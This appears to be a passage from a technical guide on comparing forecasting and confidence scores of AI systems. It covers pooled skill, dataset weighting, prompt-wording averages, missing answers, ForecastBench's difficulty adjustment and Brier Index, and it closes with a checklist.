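The expert on even-odds questions gets the better average, although the other forecaster perfectly predicts the rare events, which make up half the questions. Always stating the base rate scores 0.0475 on rare events, so predicting them perfectly can improve the overall average by only 0.024. Someone who wants warnings of major earthquakes and chose by the average would pick the wrong forecaster.

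The ranking by skill score depends on how the scores are combined. Averaging the two skill scores gives the rare-event expert 0.5 and the other 0.2, but calculating a single skill score from the average Brier score and the average baseline gives them 0.16 and 0.34. The table is more useful than either summary, since the first method treats the two kinds of question as equally important and the second gives more weight to questions with more uncertain outcomes.

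Pooled skill is especially misleading when models predict whether their own answers are true on several datasets. If the easy and hard questions in the earlier example came from two datasets, the model that outputs only 0.95 or 0.05 would still have a pooled skill of 0.81 but no skill within either dataset. It would only have to tell the datasets apart, which may be easy from the format of the questions.

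Pooling datasets can make rankings misleading. If the strong model is right 60% of the time on both datasets and states 0.9 or 0.3 as before, its skill is 0.375 on each dataset and on the two combined. The model that states only the two rates has a higher pooled skill, 0.81, even though only the strong model can pick out likely mistakes within a dataset. AUROC has the same weakness, since the AUROC of the model that states only the two rates is 0.5 within each dataset but 0.95 on the two combined.

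The solution is to calculate skill or AUROC within each dataset before averaging. In XDecideBench, Šuppa and Kopčan calculate skill separately for each dataset and language, then average with equal weights up to the suite level, but never across suites.

### How the questions were chosen

The choice of questions must not depend on anything that reveals the outcome. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset had settled early. The dataset included only questions settled by January 2024. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which only a "yes" could have settled by then. A model can score well on such questions by inferring the answer from their inclusion, without forecasting anything.

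Choosing test questions by their hidden probabilities also distorts the scores. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests forecasts about simulated worlds, considers picking worlds whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A forecaster who knows how such worlds usually turn out, but not how the testers picked them, would do worse than someone who always says 0.5, unless the average probability is normally 0.5 too. Choosing by features the forecaster can see, such as the type of question, doesn't have this effect.

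### Weighting by prompt or by dataset

Suppose method A beats method B by 0.02 on a dataset of 900 prompts and loses by 0.05 on a dataset of 100. A wins by 0.013 if every prompt counts equally, but B wins by 0.015 if both datasets count equally. Weighting by prompt makes sense if the prompts resemble those the model will get in use, and weighting by dataset makes sense if each dataset represents a different task and its size is arbitrary. The researcher should choose the weighting before seeing the results. If A wins on every dataset, the choice affects only the size of its lead.

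Repeated forecasts raise the same issue. In the tournament that Merkle and Hartman analysed, competitors updated their forecasts daily, and some questions were open for months while others closed within a week. The organisers averaged the daily scores for each question before averaging over questions. Otherwise the questions that stayed open longest would have had the most influence.

Weighting groups of questions equally can give a few questions a lot of influence on the average. ForecastBench gives equal weight to "market" questions, which come from forecasting sites, and "dataset" questions, which it generates from sources such as stock prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark, points out that the human forecasters' overall score rests on 57 settled market questions and 521 dataset questions. Each market question therefore counts about nine times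 as much as a dataset question.

Sometimes the weights hardly matter. *ForecastBench-Sim* deliberately oversampled some questions, then checked whether weighting them back to their original proportions changed the results. The models' average score was 0.141 one way and 0.143 the other, and their ranking was nearly the same. This check is easy and worth doing whenever the choice of weights is debatable.

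### Averaging over prompt wordings

Because stated confidence depends on the wording of the request, a careful test uses several wordings. There are two ways to combine them, and they give different scores. One is to score each prediction and average the scores. The other is to average the predictions and score the result. For K predictions about the same answer:

Average score = score of the average prediction + variance of the predictions

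Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 to a true answer under three wordings of the prompt. The average of the three squared errors is 0.117. The average prediction is 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.027 is the variance of the three predictions.

The Brier score of the average prediction can therefore never be worse than the average of the individual scores, as Murphy also shows for repeated runs of his system. Comparing one method's average prediction over five wordings with a single prediction from another method would be unfair. The average score is what a user can expect from asking once with a randomly chosen wording. The score of the average prediction applies to a system that asks several times and combines the results, which takes several times as much computation.

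Picking the wording with the best score on the test questions would also be unfair, since some of its lead would be luck, so the wording should be chosen on separate questions. The answers also have to stay the same across wordings, because changing the answers changes the labels the predictions are scored against.

### Refusals and missing answers

If the strong model gives no probability for the answers it would have rated at 0.3, its score depends on how the test handles the missing probabilities.

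| Treatment of the missing half | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None missing | 0.15 |
| Leave them out | 0.09 |
| Count them as 0.5 | 0.17 |

Leaving out missing predictions rewards a model for avoiding hard cases. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) averages only over questions with a valid forecast. This is harmless if failures are rare and random, but not if a system fails mostly on difficult questions.

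ForecastBench counts a missing forecast as 0.5, which removes most of this incentive. It also requires a model to have forecasts for at least 95% of the questions to appear on its leaderboard. Šuppa and Kopčan treat a refusal or an invalid output as equal probabilities for all options, and they report the share of valid outputs beside each score. One of their models, Solar Decide, can't handle more than 26 options, so every case in a 60-option task counted as a uniform guess. ConfidenceBench has a similar rule for refusals.

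But counting a skipped question as a forecast of 0.5 is not neutral either. On stock prices, where Murphy's system did no better than chance, skipping a question barely affects the score. On a question about a very unlikely event, a model that skips scores 0.25 when nearly everyone else scores close to 0. An overconfident model can gain by refusing. If it would have said 0.9 for an answer with probability t of being true, its expected score would have been 0.81 − 0.8t, which is worse than 0.25 whenever t is below 0.7.

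*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes another way to score people who joined a question late. For the days they missed, the organisers gave them the median score of the other forecasters in their group. This avoids penalising them for a hard question, but it also gives them an average result for forecasts they did not make.

Murphy's experiments show how large the effect can be. He tested whether a forecasting system improves if it keeps a running summary of its evidence and its current probability. He left out the results for Kimi K2.5 because the comparison mostly measured whether the system finished. It submitted a forecast for 82.4% of market questions with the summary but only 6.2% without it, and failed runs counted as 0.5, so the gain from the summary looked large.

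Each squared error lies between 0 and 1, so if 2% of predictions are missing, filling them in differently can change the average by at most 0.02. If one method leads by more than that, its lead can't be due to the missing predictions.

### Methods that change the answers too

Further training, or asking a model to reason before it answers, may change both its answers and its confidence. If the answers change, the two versions have different labels, and comparing them has the same problems as comparing two different models. For example, if both versions assign 0.9 to every answer, the more accurate one gets the lower Brier score even though it is no better at telling which of its answers are true.

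To isolate the effect on judgement, a researcher can save the old version's answers and have both versions judge them. In this example, both would get the same score. It's best to repeat the test with the new version's answers, since the version that judges one set better may judge the other worse. Like any test on a shared pool of answers, this one leaves out P(IK) and may not show how a version treats its own answers.

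When the aim is to choose between complete systems, the comparison should give credit for better answers. It should include accuracy as well as the Brier score, because a model can lower its Brier score by giving false answers and assigning them a low probability of being true.

### Forecasters who answered different questions

ForecastBench compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and newer AI systems have answered later sets. Comparing their raw Brier scores would be misleading because some sets may be easier than others. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) makes the same point about people who choose their own questions, since they can lower their scores by picking easy ones.

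ForecastBench's main leaderboard adjusts for the difficulty of market questions by subtracting the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due from each forecaster's squared error. If the market price was 0.8 and the event happened, the question's difficulty is 0.04. A forecaster who predicted 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 and an adjusted score of 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. The amount subtracted doesn't depend on the forecaster's prediction, so honest predictions still have the best expected score.

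Without a market price, we have to estimate a question's difficulty from the scores. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average score of all the systems that answered a question from each system's score. This is simple, but it makes a question look easy if only strong systems answered it.

A two-way fixed-effects model, which ForecastBench uses for market questions on its baseline leaderboard, adjusts for differences in question difficulty. It treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect, estimated together. Suppose forecaster A scores 0.05 on question 1 and 0.20 on question 2, while B scores 0.15 on question 2 and 0.35 on question 3. A has the better raw average, at 0.125 against 0.25. But B did better on the only question they share, so B comes out ahead by 0.05 in the model. This result depends entirely on question 2. In a large test, A and B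 can also be compared through other forecasters who answered questions from both sets.

Some studies, including *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* and *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, also divide by the spread of scores on each question. This weakens the incentive to be honest, because the spread depends on the outcome. Suppose two other forecasters say 0.1 and 0.3. Their scores differ by 0.08 if the event doesn't happen and by 0.32 if it does, so after dividing, an error counts four times as much when the event doesn't happen. By the earlier formula for weighted scores, someone who believes the probability is 0.2 should then report about 0.06. Subtracting the average without dividing avoids this problem.

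### ForecastBench's new metric

In March 2026, ForecastBench replaced the Brier score on its leaderboard with the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that squared units are hard for readers to understand. On the rescaled score, higher is better, and always saying 0.5 gets 50. At the time, superforecasters' adjusted Brier score of 0.086 became 70.6, and the best AI systems' 0.103 became 67.9.

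Their post first described the index as strictly proper, but they withdrew that claim on March 5 after readers pointed out the mistake. For a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between prediction and outcome, which rewards exaggerating one's confidence. This incentive is already small with ten independent questions and almost disappears with many.

The new metric can change the ranking only if some averaging comes after the square root. Murphy averages the index for market questions with the index for dataset questions, which puts the system Cassi ahead of Grok 4.20, at 70.8 against 70.5. Averaging the Brier scores for the two question types instead puts Grok 4.20 ahead, at 0.096 against 0.098.

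Those two systems also answered different numbers of questions, which can affect the comparison. For example, Murphy's own system scored 73.3 on two rounds of questions, while Grok scored 70.5 on the first round only, a gap of 2.8 points. On the first round alone, the gap was 1.4 points, which could easily have been chance.

### What the adjustment cannot fix

Dominus reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested its adjustment in simulations where the true ranking was known. The adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. This is good evidence that the adjustment helps, but several problems remain.

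- **The index drifts.** After subtracting the difficulty of each question, ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty and converts the result to the index. The superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions has stayed at −0.0173, but their index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the average question got harder. Index values from different dates are not comparable.
- **Difficulty affects forecasters differently.** The adjustment assumes that a question that is harder for the market by some amount is harder for everyone by the same amount. Dominus estimates that the average forecaster's score worsens by only about two-thirds of that amount. Someone who happens to get hard questions therefore looks too good. For the superforecasters, correcting for this changes −0.0173 only to −0.0179.
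- **The price does much of the work.** Forecasters saw a market price from ten days before the due date. Copying it would have given an index of about 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi, the best AI system. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, relies on these adjusted scores. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the extrapolation becomes less reliable every month. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the superforecasters are still ahead. On market questions, Cassi's adjusted score is −0.0220 and the superforecasters' is −0.0173. The intervals are wide and overlap, which fits parity better than a clear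 lead for either side. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. If people and AI systems answered the same new questions, most of the adjustment would be unnecessary.

### A short checklist

1. Check that both methods judge the same answers and use the same labels. If they don't, report accuracy, skill and AUROC as well.
2. Choose the questions, weights and prompt wordings before looking at the test results.
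3. Calculate the difference for each answer, then average within each question or group of related questions before estimating the standard error.
4. Give results for each dataset, and don't calculate skill or AUROC on a mixture.
5. State how many predictions are missing and what replaced them.
6. If forecasters answered different questions, explain the adjustment and show the result on the questions they share.
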